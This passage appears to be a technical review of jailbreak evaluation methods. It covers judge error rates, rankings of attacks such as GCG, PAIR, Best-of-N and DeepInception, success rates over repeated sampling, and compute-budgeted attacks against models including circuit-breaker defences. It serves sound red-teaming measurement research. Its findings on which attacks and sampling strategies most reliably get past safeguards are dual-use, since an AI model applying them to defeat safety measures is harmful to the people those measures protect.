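The HarmBench judge did less well in an independent check. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judge's developers had validated it on 600 human-labelled samples. Eiras and colleagues tested it on 100 labelled responses, half of them harmful. It missed 12 per cent of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 22 per cent of the harmless ones. When a language model rewrote the responses as stories, the human labels did not change, but the judge missed 36 per cent of the harmful ones. It missed 24 per cent when they were rewritten in a formal news style and 14 per cent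 when they were rewritten as bullet points. These rates are rough because each group had only 50 responses, but the effect of the story style is large. An attack that makes the model answer in fiction may therefore succeed more often than its HarmBench score indicates.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports more favourable figures for six judges tested on two human-labelled sets. The first set has 400 responses to five attacks, including GCG, and the second has 330 responses to eight attacks, with explicit refusals left out. The rubric version of StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 89.5 per cent of the first set and 93.0 per cent of the second. HarmBench agreed on 88.3 per cent of the first. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, performed best on both sets. It wrongly marked only 5.8 per cent of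 the failed attacks in the first set as successful, and 3.9 per cent in the second.

Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when successes are rare. Only 73 of the 330 responses in the second set were successes, so a judge that labelled every response a failure would be 78 per cent accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was 85.5 per cent accurate, but more than a third of the responses it labelled successes were failures. Mu also points out that each dataset came from a team that had designed one of the six judges.

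### Eight attacks, three rankings

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much a conclusion can depend on the criterion for success. The study ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B with the same 50 requests. It evaluated the responses by keyword matching, by a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, and by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that followed the StrongREJECT rubric. The table gives the success rates in per cent, averaged over the three attacked models.

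| Attack | Keyword matching | Preference classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR (another model revises the prompt) | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepInception (nested science fiction) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
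| Persuasive rephrasing | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Example conversations before the request | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |

Translation into low-resource languages (those with little training data) came first under two criteria and last under the third. It succeeded on 144 of 150 request-model pairs by keyword matching, but on only 4 by the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of Vicuna's 50 final responses merely translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

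The classifier recorded a far higher success rate for translation than the rubric did but no successes for DeepInception, so no constant factor converts one column into another. DeepInception produces fiction, which also caused trouble for the HarmBench judge in the tests by Eiras and colleagues.

Keyword matching was also sometimes stricter than the rubric. With persuasive rephrasing on Vicuna, it counted 46 successes and the rubric counted 50. For the four requests that make up the difference, every response contained a listed refusal phrase, but the rubric judge still rated at least one response a success. Those responses may have refused and then answered, or the judge may have been wrong. The judge is a Qwen3 model that also helped write the persuasive prompts, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked it against human labels for this task. The low score for translation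 is more reliable because the researchers read many of the responses.

The eight attacks had different numbers of attempts, so the rows can't be compared fairly. The number of attempts also affects how much a judge's mistakes matter. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 the 50 unmodified requests and sampled 100 responses to each at a temperature of 0.8. With only one response per request, there were no successes by any criterion. With 100, the success rate was 100 per cent by keyword matching, 80 per cent by the classifier and 50 per cent by the rubric. One of the researchers inspected the responses informally and estimated the rate at about 42 per cent.

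As the number of samples grows, the model has more chances to give a harmful answer, and the judge has more chances to mistake a harmless one for a success. If the judge makes this mistake with probability $f$, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in $n$ harmless responses is $1 - (1-f)^n$, the same formula as for real successes. With 100 harmless responses per request, an error rate of 1 per cent would produce a false success on 63 per cent of requests, and even 0.1 per cent would do so on almost 10 per cent. A judge that is accurate enough for single responses can therefore be far too lenient for the best of 100. The 42 per cent from reading the responses suggests that most of the rubric's successes were real, though it rests on one person's impression.

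### Judges on the text that attacks produce

The largest human check of judges on attack output, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), gives much worse results. It covers 100 HarmBench requests, four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five ways of prompting them: unaltered requests, GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N. People labelled 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant harmful. They counted partial compliance and answers that would not work as harmful, which is a fairly lenient standard for attack success.

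The researchers labelled only responses that the small StrongREJECT model had scored above 0.5. People considered 1,437 of these harmful, or 22 per cent, so almost four in five of the judge's successes in this sample were false. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but the counts fit its description of the ratings.) The most common rating was 1, defined as an explicit refusal. The share of false successes depends on the mix of attacks, and Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives even a rare error many chances to occur.

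The researchers then tested four other judges, including HarmBench's, on 2,746 of the responses, half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The HarmBench judge's accuracy on responses to unaltered requests ranged from 45 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 58 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

These figures differ from the accuracy of around 90 per cent that Mu reports, partly because of which responses were judged. A judge that recognised 900 plain refusals and guessed on 100 difficult responses would be right 95 per cent of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept only responses that had already satisfied one judge, which removed most of the easy cases and concentrated the errors that judges share. Its accuracy figures therefore apply to hard cases, not to all responses.

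That cannot be the whole explanation, because Mu's second set also leaves out refusals. But its responses all came from GPT-4o mini and mostly answered fluent prompts. Smaller models that receive optimised suffixes or randomly altered text may produce stranger responses. Mu also used a different judge, running the StrongREJECT rubric on a 27-billion-parameter model instead of using the small one. Neither study tested a defence such as circuit breakers, which are designed to make models produce garbled text and could make judging even harder.

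### When the search optimises the verdict

Suppose that a share $a$ of responses is truly harmful, and that the judge misses a share $\beta$ of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of the rest. The reported success rate is then

$$(1-\beta)\,a + \alpha\,(1-a).$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were the same for every attack and summed to less than 1, the judge would distort the success rates but preserve the ranking of attacks. If they vary between attacks, the ranking can reverse. For example, attack A might elicit harmful responses 30 per cent of the time and attack B 20 per cent, with the judge missing a tenth of the harmful responses to each. If the judge also wrongly flags 5 per cent of A's harmless responses and 30 per cent of B's, the measured success rates will be 30.5 per cent for A and 42 per cent for B.

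An attack that uses the judge's score as its reward tends to create such a difference, because $\alpha$ may rise during the search. If it does, an error rate measured on other text no longer applies. GCG with the affirmative loss doesn't have this tendency. Best-of-N is in between, because it picks the highest-scoring response but doesn't use the score to choose the next prompt.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports how often one judge, JailJudge, would score a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 64 per cent for responses to GCG and 48 per cent for responses to REINFORCE-GCG, where guessing would give 50 per cent. One would expect this drop if optimising a judge's score removed the differences that judges can detect. But the figures cover one judge on one model, and with about 140 responses per attack, each would have a standard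 error of around five points.

The researchers also report that responses did not become more harmful by human standards as the attacks went on, and suggest that the searches may be optimizing for noise in the judge. Their data cannot quite show this, because they labelled only responses that a judge had accepted. A search could produce many more harmful responses without changing the harmful share of the labelled ones.

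Correcting for false successes can reverse a ranking even without deliberate optimisation. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its judged successes that people confirmed.

### Safeguards and what each rules out

Using a separate judge for the final evaluation rules out successes that depend on the quirks of the judge that guided the search. Mazeika and colleagues recommended such held-out classifiers in 2024 and warned that reporting the score an attack has optimised can lead to substantial gaming. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* still uses the same GPT-4o judge to select targets during the search and to score the results. It does so on the grounds that every method is then scored by the same judge, but only one of the methods compared used that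 judge during its search.

A second judge does not help with mistakes that both judges make, and such mistakes seem to be common. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous about a request and still disagreed with the human labels. One judge was right 54 per cent of the time overall, but only 17 per cent on responses that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges made their mistakes independently, the second figure would also have been near 54 per cent. A majority vote among similar judges therefore offers little protection.

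Geisler and colleagues evaluate responses longer than those rewarded during the search. This can expose an attack that produces only a harmful-looking start, but it doesn't correct the judge's other errors. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, average one judge's verdicts over 100 continuations of each possible first token they test. The extra samples reduce the effect of chance but don't correct systematic errors in the verdicts.

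Only people can catch the errors that all judges share, and whether they do depends largely on which responses they read. *RedDarwin* (2026) reports that two people agreed with its judge on 95 and 96 of 100 sampled responses. High overall agreement can hide a serious problem if successes are rare. A judge that wrongly accepted five responses out of 100 and correctly rejected the other 95 would also agree with people 95 per cent of the time.

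Separate rates for the two kinds of error are more informative. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), an attack that gets live feedback from the judge that also scores it, two doctoral students labelled 300 conversations. The researchers estimated that the judge wrongly flags about 12 per cent of harmless conversations and misses about 15 per cent of harmful ones. They conclude that the reported success rate should be within about 2.5 points of the true rate. By the formula above, this holds only if the true rate is between roughly 35 and 54 per cent, where the two kinds of error nearly cancel. At a true rate of 10 per cent, the reported rate would be about 19 per cent, and at 90 per cent it would be about 78.

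Reading only the judge's successes takes less work and is enough to estimate how many are false, but it cannot reveal harmful responses that the judge missed. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) uses such an audit for an attack optimised against a judge. If people confirm a share $p$ of the successes, and the judge found $K_z$ successes for request $z$, the corrected success rate over $B$ requests is

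$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{z=1}^{B}\big[1-(1-p)^{K_z}\big].$$

Each term is the chance that at least one of the successes is real. With $p = 0.25$, one success counts as 0.25 and ten count as 0.94.

The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when the judge reads ten similar responses to the same request. If its reported successes are always wrong for one request and right half the time for another, $p$ averages 0.25. After ten reported successes on each, the corrected rate is 94 per cent, but the attack has really succeeded only on the second request. The correction is likely to be too small for attacks that collect many successes per request.

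Even so, the audit is useful evidence on whether judge-rewarded attacks do more than fool the judge. The corrected success rates were lower than reported, especially against a model with circuit breakers, but the optimised attack still clearly outperformed the method it was built on.

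## Success rates over repeated samples and attack settings

A judge's verdict concerns one response, but people can put the same request to a deployed model any number of times. Let $\theta_i$ be the probability that a single attempt at request $i$ succeeds. Over $K$ requests, the expected success rates with one sample and with $n$ independent samples are

$$\text{ASR}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i, \qquad \text{ASR}_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[1-(1-\theta_i)^n\big].$$

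$\text{ASR}_n$ counts a request as broken if at least one of the $n$ responses succeeds. (In some papers, "ASR@512" refers to responses of 512 tokens, not to 512 attempts.)

Suppose a model answers a request harmfully once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who samples 1,000 responses has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones. If users make a million attempts, they will get about ten harmful answers, and the chance that they get none is about one in 22,000. $\text{ASR}_1$ is the better guide when each harmful answer does a small, separate amount of damage, because the total damage grows with the average. If one harmful answer is enough to do the damage, for example because the recipient can share it, a model with many users must be judged by $\text{ASR}_n$ for a large $n$. Developers can reduce $n$ by limiting retries or closing accounts, but tests of the model alone don't measure the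 effect of these restrictions.

### The same prompt, new prompts and new settings

Papers report three different things as repeated attempts: sampling another response to the same prompt, trying a new prompt for the same request, and running the attack with different settings.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates the number of prompts from the number of responses to each. If a given prompt draws a harmful response with probability $p$, the success rate with $n$ random prompts and $m$ responses to each is

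$$\text{ASR}_{n,m} = \Big\langle 1-\big[\big\langle (1-p)^m \big\rangle_{\text{prompts}}\big]^n \Big\rangle_{\text{requests}},$$

where the angle brackets denote averages. The inner average is the chance that all $m$ responses to a random prompt fail. Suppose that for some request, one prompt in 100 works half the time and the others never work.

| How the tester spends 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
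|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 100 responses | 1% |
| 10 prompts, 10 responses each | 9.6% |
| 100 prompts, 1 response each | 39% |

The expected number of harmful responses is the same in every row. When the tester draws prompts at random, spreading the attempts over more prompts raises the chance of success, unless all the prompts are equally good, in which case it makes no difference.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request and tried each altered version once. With 500 attempts per request, this succeeded on 24 to 68 per cent of requests, depending on which of three closed models they attacked. Those rates were 3.5 to 22 times as high as the rates from sampling 500 responses to the unaltered request. Most of the variety came from the altered prompts. When the researchers set the temperature to 0,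 which removed almost all the variety from sampling, the final success rates on text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

Hughes and colleagues found that prompts that had worked once often failed when tried again. At temperature 1, these prompts produced harmful responses 15 per cent of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A Best-of-N success therefore shows that a prompt can produce a harmful response, but not how often it would do so.

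Attempts also have to differ. With a fixed prompt and greedy decoding, every attempt produces the same response, apart from rounding differences. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting the number of distinct responses divided by $n$, which was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main tests. This check catches exact repetition but not refusals that differ only in wording.

The tester draws repeated samples at random but chooses attack settings from a list. A success rate over 36 settings therefore applies only to those settings, and no formula extends it to untested ones.

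### Why the average from single samples is not enough

Suppose an attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time with one sample on each of two models. On the first model, every request has a success probability of 0.10, so the success rate with 50 samples is $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or about 99.5 per cent. On the second, some requests are much harder than others.

A convenient description of such differences is the Beta distribution, which has the density

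$$f(\theta) = \frac{\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}, \qquad B(a,b) = \int_0^1 \theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}\,d\theta,$$

and the mean $a/(a+b)$. The chance that all $n$ attempts at a random request fail is the average of $(1-\theta)^n$:

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^n f(\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{1}{B(a,b)}\int_0^1 \theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b+n-1}\,d\theta = \frac{B(a,b+n)}{B(a,b)}.$$

Multiplying the density by $(1-\theta)^n$ only raises an exponent, so the result is another Beta function. The success rate is therefore

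$$\text{ASR}_n = 1-\frac{B(a,b+n)}{B(a,b)}.$$

For large $n$, the remainder shrinks like a power of $n$:

$$\frac{B(a,b+n)}{B(a,b)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,n^{-a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. With $a = 0.5$, halving the share of unbroken requests takes four times as many attempts, and with $a = 0.25$ it takes sixteen times as many.

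If the second model's per-request success probabilities follow Beta(0.5, 4.5), their mean is also 0.10, but the expected share of requests with no success after 50 samples is about 0.28. The table adds a third model on which a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do.

| Samples per request | Every request at 0.10 | Beta(0.5, 4.5) | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
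| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 72% | 10% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 93.5% | 10% |

For a given $\text{ASR}_1$, $\text{ASR}_n$ is highest when every request has the same success probability and lowest under the all-or-nothing model. A published rate of 10 per cent from one sample per request is therefore compatible with anything from 10 to 99.5 per cent at 50 samples. To narrow this range, the tester has to try at least some requests more than once. Adding more requests with one sample each would not help, because a single yes/no outcome per request has the same distribution under all three models.

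Under Beta(0.5, 4.5), 23 per cent of requests have a success probability below 0.01, and for most of these, all 50 of 50 attempts fail. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the slow decline in general terms. The probability that all $n$ attempts on a given request fail falls exponentially with $n$, but if enough requests have success probabilities near zero, the average over all requests follows a power law. In the Beta model, $a$ sets the exponent because it determines how many requests have success probabilities near zero.

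### Forecasting large numbers of attempts

Hughes and colleagues observed the power law before there was a model of it for jailbreaks. With up to 10,000 altered prompts for each of 159 HarmBench requests, Best-of-N succeeded on 89 per cent of requests for GPT-4o and 78 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered request had succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time on the latter. The growth roughly followed

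$$-\log \text{ASR}_n = c\,n^{-d},$$

with $c$ and $d$ fitted separately for each model. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points on text, but it consistently came out too low for the models on which the attack worked best.

The researchers checked these rates by reading every response that the automatic judge had flagged, which is an unusual safeguard. But the attack stopped at the first flagged response, so if they later rejected it, the request counted as a failed attack even though further attempts might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening of some curves to this.

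Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested whether the Beta model can predict success at 1,000 attempts from 100. They used the same number of HarmBench requests with two target models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, and two judges. Their three attacks were the random text changes from Best-of-N, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes (ADV-LLM), and a reasoning model trained to rewrite requests (Jailbreak-R1). For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates. They then drew 100 of those attempts, fitted $a$ and $b$ to the number of successes on each request, and calculated

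$$\text{ASR}_n \approx 1 - (1-\text{ASR}_m)\Big(\frac{m}{n}\Big)^{a},$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts observed. If 80 per cent of requests were broken after 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.5, for example, the forecast for 1,000 is 93.7 per cent.

The method's average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that inserts each request's observed success rate into $1-(1-\theta)^n$. The simpler method treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, so it tends to forecast too low and is not very hard to beat. The true rate was also above 97 per cent in half of the 12 combinations, which leaves little room for error. On the other six, the average error was about 2.5 points for the method and 17.3 for the simpler one. The method's largest error was 6 points, for the random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini.

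One pair of results from Feng and colleagues shows why the shape of the distribution matters. Against GPT-4.1 mini, with the HarmBench judge, the fitted distributions imply single-sample rates of about 27 per cent for ADV-LLM and 15 per cent for the random text changes. The text changes overtook ADV-LLM at about 15 attempts, and at 1,000 they had broken 93 per cent of the requests against 75. Their $a$ was 0.37, compared with 0.16 for ADV-LLM. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows quickly when $a$ is small, but their formula and these results imply the opposite.)

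The forecasts depend on requests with very low success probabilities, which 100 attempts reveal least about. A request with a success probability of 0.001 produces no success in 100 attempts about 90 per cent of the time, and then cannot be distinguished from an unbreakable one. In the plain Beta model, every request breaks eventually, so the success rate approaches 1. Feng and colleagues also give a version in which a share $\pi$ of requests is unbreakable, so the success rate can never exceed $1-\pi$. The Beta distribution passed their goodness-of-fit tests in 9 of the 12 combinations. The $\theta$ in their model is the probability that the judge labels an attempt a success, so an accurate forecast also includes the judge's false successes.

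Biroli disputes the Beta model and the fixed power law. In his alternative, the logarithm of a request's success probability roughly follows a normal distribution. This model implies fewer requests with extremely small success probabilities, so the exponent keeps rising as $n$ grows and unbroken requests become rare sooner. He fitted both models to at most 100 prompts per request and extrapolated to 10,000 on two Qwen models. His model's forecasts of the share of unbroken requests were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. The difference matters less when hardly any requests are left unbroken, since a factor of two then changes the success rate by a fraction of a percentage point.

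He also suggests why some reports find that success speeds up at very large $n$. In a finite set of requests, the hardest one eventually accounts for nearly all remaining failures, and the chance that all $n$ attempts on a single request fail falls exponentially. The apparent speed-up would then result from the small dataset. In his data, from 400 requests, it began after a few hundred prompts under one judge.

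Biroli mostly varied the prompts by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an ordinary user cannot do. He adjusted the noise for each model to keep the success rate per attempt low, so the rates do not show how these models compare under an ordinary attack. The rates depend even more on the judge. Granite Guardian, his main judge, flagged 4.4 per cent of responses, while HarmBench's judge flagged 0.3 per cent. In a sample from one model, human reviewers considered only 14 per cent of Granite's flagged responses harmful, compared with 79 per cent of HarmBench's. His model still forecast better than the Beta model with HarmBench's labels, which supports the claim about the curve's shape, but the curve's height depends almost entirely on the judge.

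Forecasts are unnecessary if the tester has already stored at least $n$ responses per request. With $k$ successes among $N$ stored responses, the chance that a random selection of $n$ contains a success is exactly

$$1-\binom{N-k}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

If 2 of 100 responses are successes, the chance of at least one success in 10 samples is 19 per cent. *Depth, Not Breadth* points out that this calculation is valid however the responses were generated, but it describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts really differ.

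### Reporting across attack settings

Most attacks have settings, such as the instructions for a model that writes the prompts or the number of revisions it may make. Papers often publish the success rate for one combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose adding two figures. Union Coverage is the share of requests that at least one tested setting breaks. The Variant Sensitivity Measure compares the best setting with the average one:

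$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

It is zero if all settings do equally well and approaches one if a single setting does almost all the work.

They measured both on 100 HarmBench requests, using nine settings of PAIR and 36 settings of bijection learning. In PAIR, another model revises the prompt. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target model a code and then sends the request in that code.

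| Attack and model | Best setting | Mean of all settings | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

On Mistral, the best setting for bijection learning had five times the average success rate, but it failed on 19 requests where other settings succeeded. For PAIR, the union covers three sets of instructions with the largest number of revisions, while the mean covers all nine settings.

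Maple and colleagues conclude that the settings complement one another because they break different requests, but the union could also exceed the best setting through chance alone. If all 36 settings were interchangeable, with one sampled response each, and the requests' success probabilities followed Beta(0.5, 4.5), each setting would succeed on about 10 per cent of requests, but their union would cover about 67 per cent. A tester could separate the two effects by running the best setting 36 times and comparing that union with the one across settings, but Maple and colleagues report no such control. Union Coverage still shows which requests someone has managed to break, but not all of the gap of 18 to 33 points above the best setting can count as evidence that the settings complement one another.

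VSM depends heavily on which settings the tester includes. On Qwen3 0.6B, 24 of the 36 settings for bijection learning never succeeded. Without them, the mean success rate would rise to 21 per cent and the VSM would fall from 0.86 to 0.59. VSMs from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers tested equivalent settings, and equivalence is hard to define for attacks with different kinds of settings.

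Maple and colleagues anticipate two other objections. One is that their proposal is too expensive, and they reply that researchers need only report the settings they have already run. The other is that the best setting shows what an attacker can do, and they reply that an attacker can also combine settings. Both replies are reasonable, and the most useful part of the proposal may be the data it requires. Nobody can calculate a union from separate success rates, so papers would have to record which requests the attack succeeded on in each setting. Readers could then use those records to calculate other summaries.

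### A continuous measure of risk

Zhou and Wang propose replacing the single yes/no outcome with a profile of the responses that a prompt could lead to. Their method forces the model to begin with each of the 100 most likely first tokens and samples 100 continuations from each. The share of these that the judge calls harmful estimates the risk $h(v)$ of starting with token $v$. They then weight the risks by the probability $\pi(v)$ that the model would start that way:

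$$\text{exposure} = \sum_v \pi(v)\,h(v).$$

If the sum includes every first token the model can produce, exposure equals the expected verdict on a random response, which is the single-sample success probability $\theta$ for that prompt. The separate terms of the sum provide the new information.

They applied this to Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B, using 100 harmful requests without any attack. For most requests, no continuation from the most likely first token was harmful. In 53, 68 and 34 per cent of these apparently safe cases, respectively, another first token led to harm at least half the time. But many of these dangerous openings are improbable. On Gemma 4, the average risk over the 100 openings was 14 per cent, while exposure was only 3.5 per cent. The decoding rule in these tests also discards the least likely tokens, so some of the risk would never appear, however often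 a user repeated the same prompt. That risk could still matter if a new prompt or a different decoding rule made those openings likely.

The profile can also show how much exposure an attack would retain if a defence steered the model away from risky openings. On Gemma 3, Zhou and Wang first chose the attack with the highest exposure from a set of nine for each request. A simulated defence cut the average exposure of these attacks from 0.97 to 0.57. When they instead chose attacks by the risk that would remain after the defence, exposure fell only from 0.91 to 0.87. Choosing by success rate without the defence would therefore have favoured attacks that were weaker against it. Zhou and Wang describe the defence as a diagnostic tool that is not ready for use.

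The main objection is that the profile needs up to 10,000 responses per prompt. The same number of ordinary samples would measure the success rate directly for any $n$ up to 10,000, so the profile is worth computing only for someone who needs to know where the risk lies. The profile also depends on a single judge, a Qwen model that is also one of the three targets. The judge labels each response as harmful or not, and it counts vague and incorrect attempts to comply as harmful. The result is continuous because it averages many of these labels, but it cannot distinguish slightly harmful responses from very harmful ones. As with ordinary success rates, exposure values from two papers would be comparable only if both used the same judge, decoding rule and response length.

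### Before comparing two published rates

Against Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, Hughes and colleagues report a 52 per cent success rate for Best-of-N, while Geisler and colleagues report 23 per cent for REINFORCE-GCG with the standard opening. Both used standard HarmBench requests, but these figures alone do not establish that random spelling changes are more than twice as effective as a gradient search.

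| | Best-of-N | REINFORCE-GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate | 52% | 23% |
| Requests | 159 | 200 |
| Condition for success | At least one harmful response to up to 10,000 different prompts | A harmful greedy response to one final prompt |
| Judge | GPT-4o, then people | HarmBench's classifier |
| Access to the model | Responses only | Weights and gradients |
| Attempts during the search | Included in the 10,000 | Hundreds of candidate prompts per round, not counted |

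Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger are based on comparisons of unlike quantities. Before comparing two rates, a reader needs to know how many attempts each request received, whether the prompt or settings changed between attempts, and the judge's rate of false successes over that many attempts. The reader also needs the decoding rule, the set of requests and the number of attempts made during the search, at least to compare how much effort each attack took. If the papers publish the number of successes and attempts for each request, the reader can recalculate both rates for the same $n$, as long as the kinds of attempt are comparable.

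Sample size matters most when successes are rare, which is the case *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines. If 300 attempts at a request all fail, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its success probability is still about 1 per cent. If the probability were that high, another 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

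## Objectives that aim at variety and rare responses

If one harmful response in 50 counts as a successful attack, the prompt does not have to make harmful responses likely. A tester might do better to stop improving the prompt early and sample more responses from it. Tim Beyer, Yan Scholten and colleagues study this choice in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026). They also propose an objective that only makes the model's responses more varied, without measuring whether they are harmful.

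### An attack as a divided budget

Beyer and colleagues describe every attack as a series of $T$ prompts, with $n_t$ responses sampled from prompt $t$. The result of the attack is the highest harmfulness score among all these responses. If $c^{\text{opt}}_t$ is the cost of producing prompt $t$ and $c^{\text{sample}}_{t,k}$ the cost of the $k$-th response to it, the tester chooses $T$ and all the $n_t$ to make that score as high as possible, subject to

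$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(c^{\text{opt}}_t + \sum_{k=1}^{n_t} c^{\text{sample}}_{t,k}\Big) \leq B,$$

where $B$ is the total budget. GCG spends nearly everything on the first term, because it samples a single response at the very end. Best-of-N spends nothing on improving prompts and samples one response from each of thousands of random variations. Few published attacks sample several responses from the same prompt.

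On Llama 3.1 8B, one step of GCG takes as many arithmetic operations as sampling 92 responses of 256 tokens, and one step of REINFORCE-GCG takes as many as sampling 392. (The absolute compute figures in the paper's appendix imply slightly lower numbers, but the ratio between the two attacks is about the same.) A GCG run of 250 steps therefore takes as much compute as sampling 23,000 responses, and running two fewer steps would free enough compute for 184 samples.

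Sampling has less of an advantage than one would expect from these numbers. Generating text is slow for the number of operations it takes, because the model produces one token at a time. Geisler and colleagues found that generating a few long responses took more than twice as long as a whole round of ordinary GCG. As Beyer and colleagues acknowledge, sampling saves time only if the hardware produces many responses at once.

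Their accounting also appears to leave out the judge. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), which compares attacks by compute, includes it. Its judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens for each verdict, while the responses are about 250 tokens long. For a target model of the same size, judging a response thus takes about eight times as much compute as generating it. One GCG step would then use as much compute as about ten judged responses, instead of 92. A smaller judge or a shorter rubric would raise that number.

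Ehghaghi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about gradient searches. On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request to reach a 50 per cent success rate, while a set of ready-made templates needed 23 trillion. But they stopped every attack after ten steps, which is very early for GCG. They also count the extra compute a larger model requires as part of its resistance. Beyer and colleagues divide by the number of parameters when they compare models, so a small model doesn't look weak just because it takes less compute to run.

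### What 50 samples add

Beyer and colleagues tested five attacks on four models, using the first 100 HarmBench requests. The attacks were GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and BEAST, a beam search that builds a suffix token by token. Two of the models have extra protection. One is Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, and the other is the version of Llama 2 7B that Qi and colleagues trained to recover after a harmful opening. Beyer and colleagues ran each attack unchanged, stored every intermediate prompt and sampled many responses to each. They scored the responses with StrongREJECT and counted a score above 0.5 as a success. They could then use the more than five billion generated tokens to work out what any division of the budget would have achieved.

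The table gives success rates in per cent with one sample and with 50.

| Model | AutoDAN | BEAST | PAIR | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 61 → 96 | 9 → 27 | 18 → 44 | 25 → 73 | 37 → 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 → 96 | 21 → 52 | 12 → 36 | 32 → 65 | 37 → 68 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1 → 8 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 5 | 3 → 12 | 4 → 13 |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 1 → 4 | 0 → 4 | 2 → 12 | 6 → 37 | 12 → 54 |

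At equal compute, Beyer and colleagues report that sampling many responses gains up to 37 percentage points over the usual single greedy response. Sampling reached the same level of harm as the usual attack with up to 100 times less compute, and 100 to 200 samples typically required the least. For higher levels of harm, the best number was close to 500, the most they tried. These results use the best division of compute between attack steps and samples, chosen in hindsight, so a tester who had to fix the number of steps in advance would do somewhat worse. Sampling showed the same advantage in tests of BEAST and PAIR on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

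Results were similar whether the samples came from the final prompt, from the last few prompts or evenly from all of them. In Biroli's calculation, spreading attempts over many prompts is better, but the calculation assumes that prompts are drawn at random. Successive prompts in a search differ by only a few tokens, which may be why spreading helped little here.

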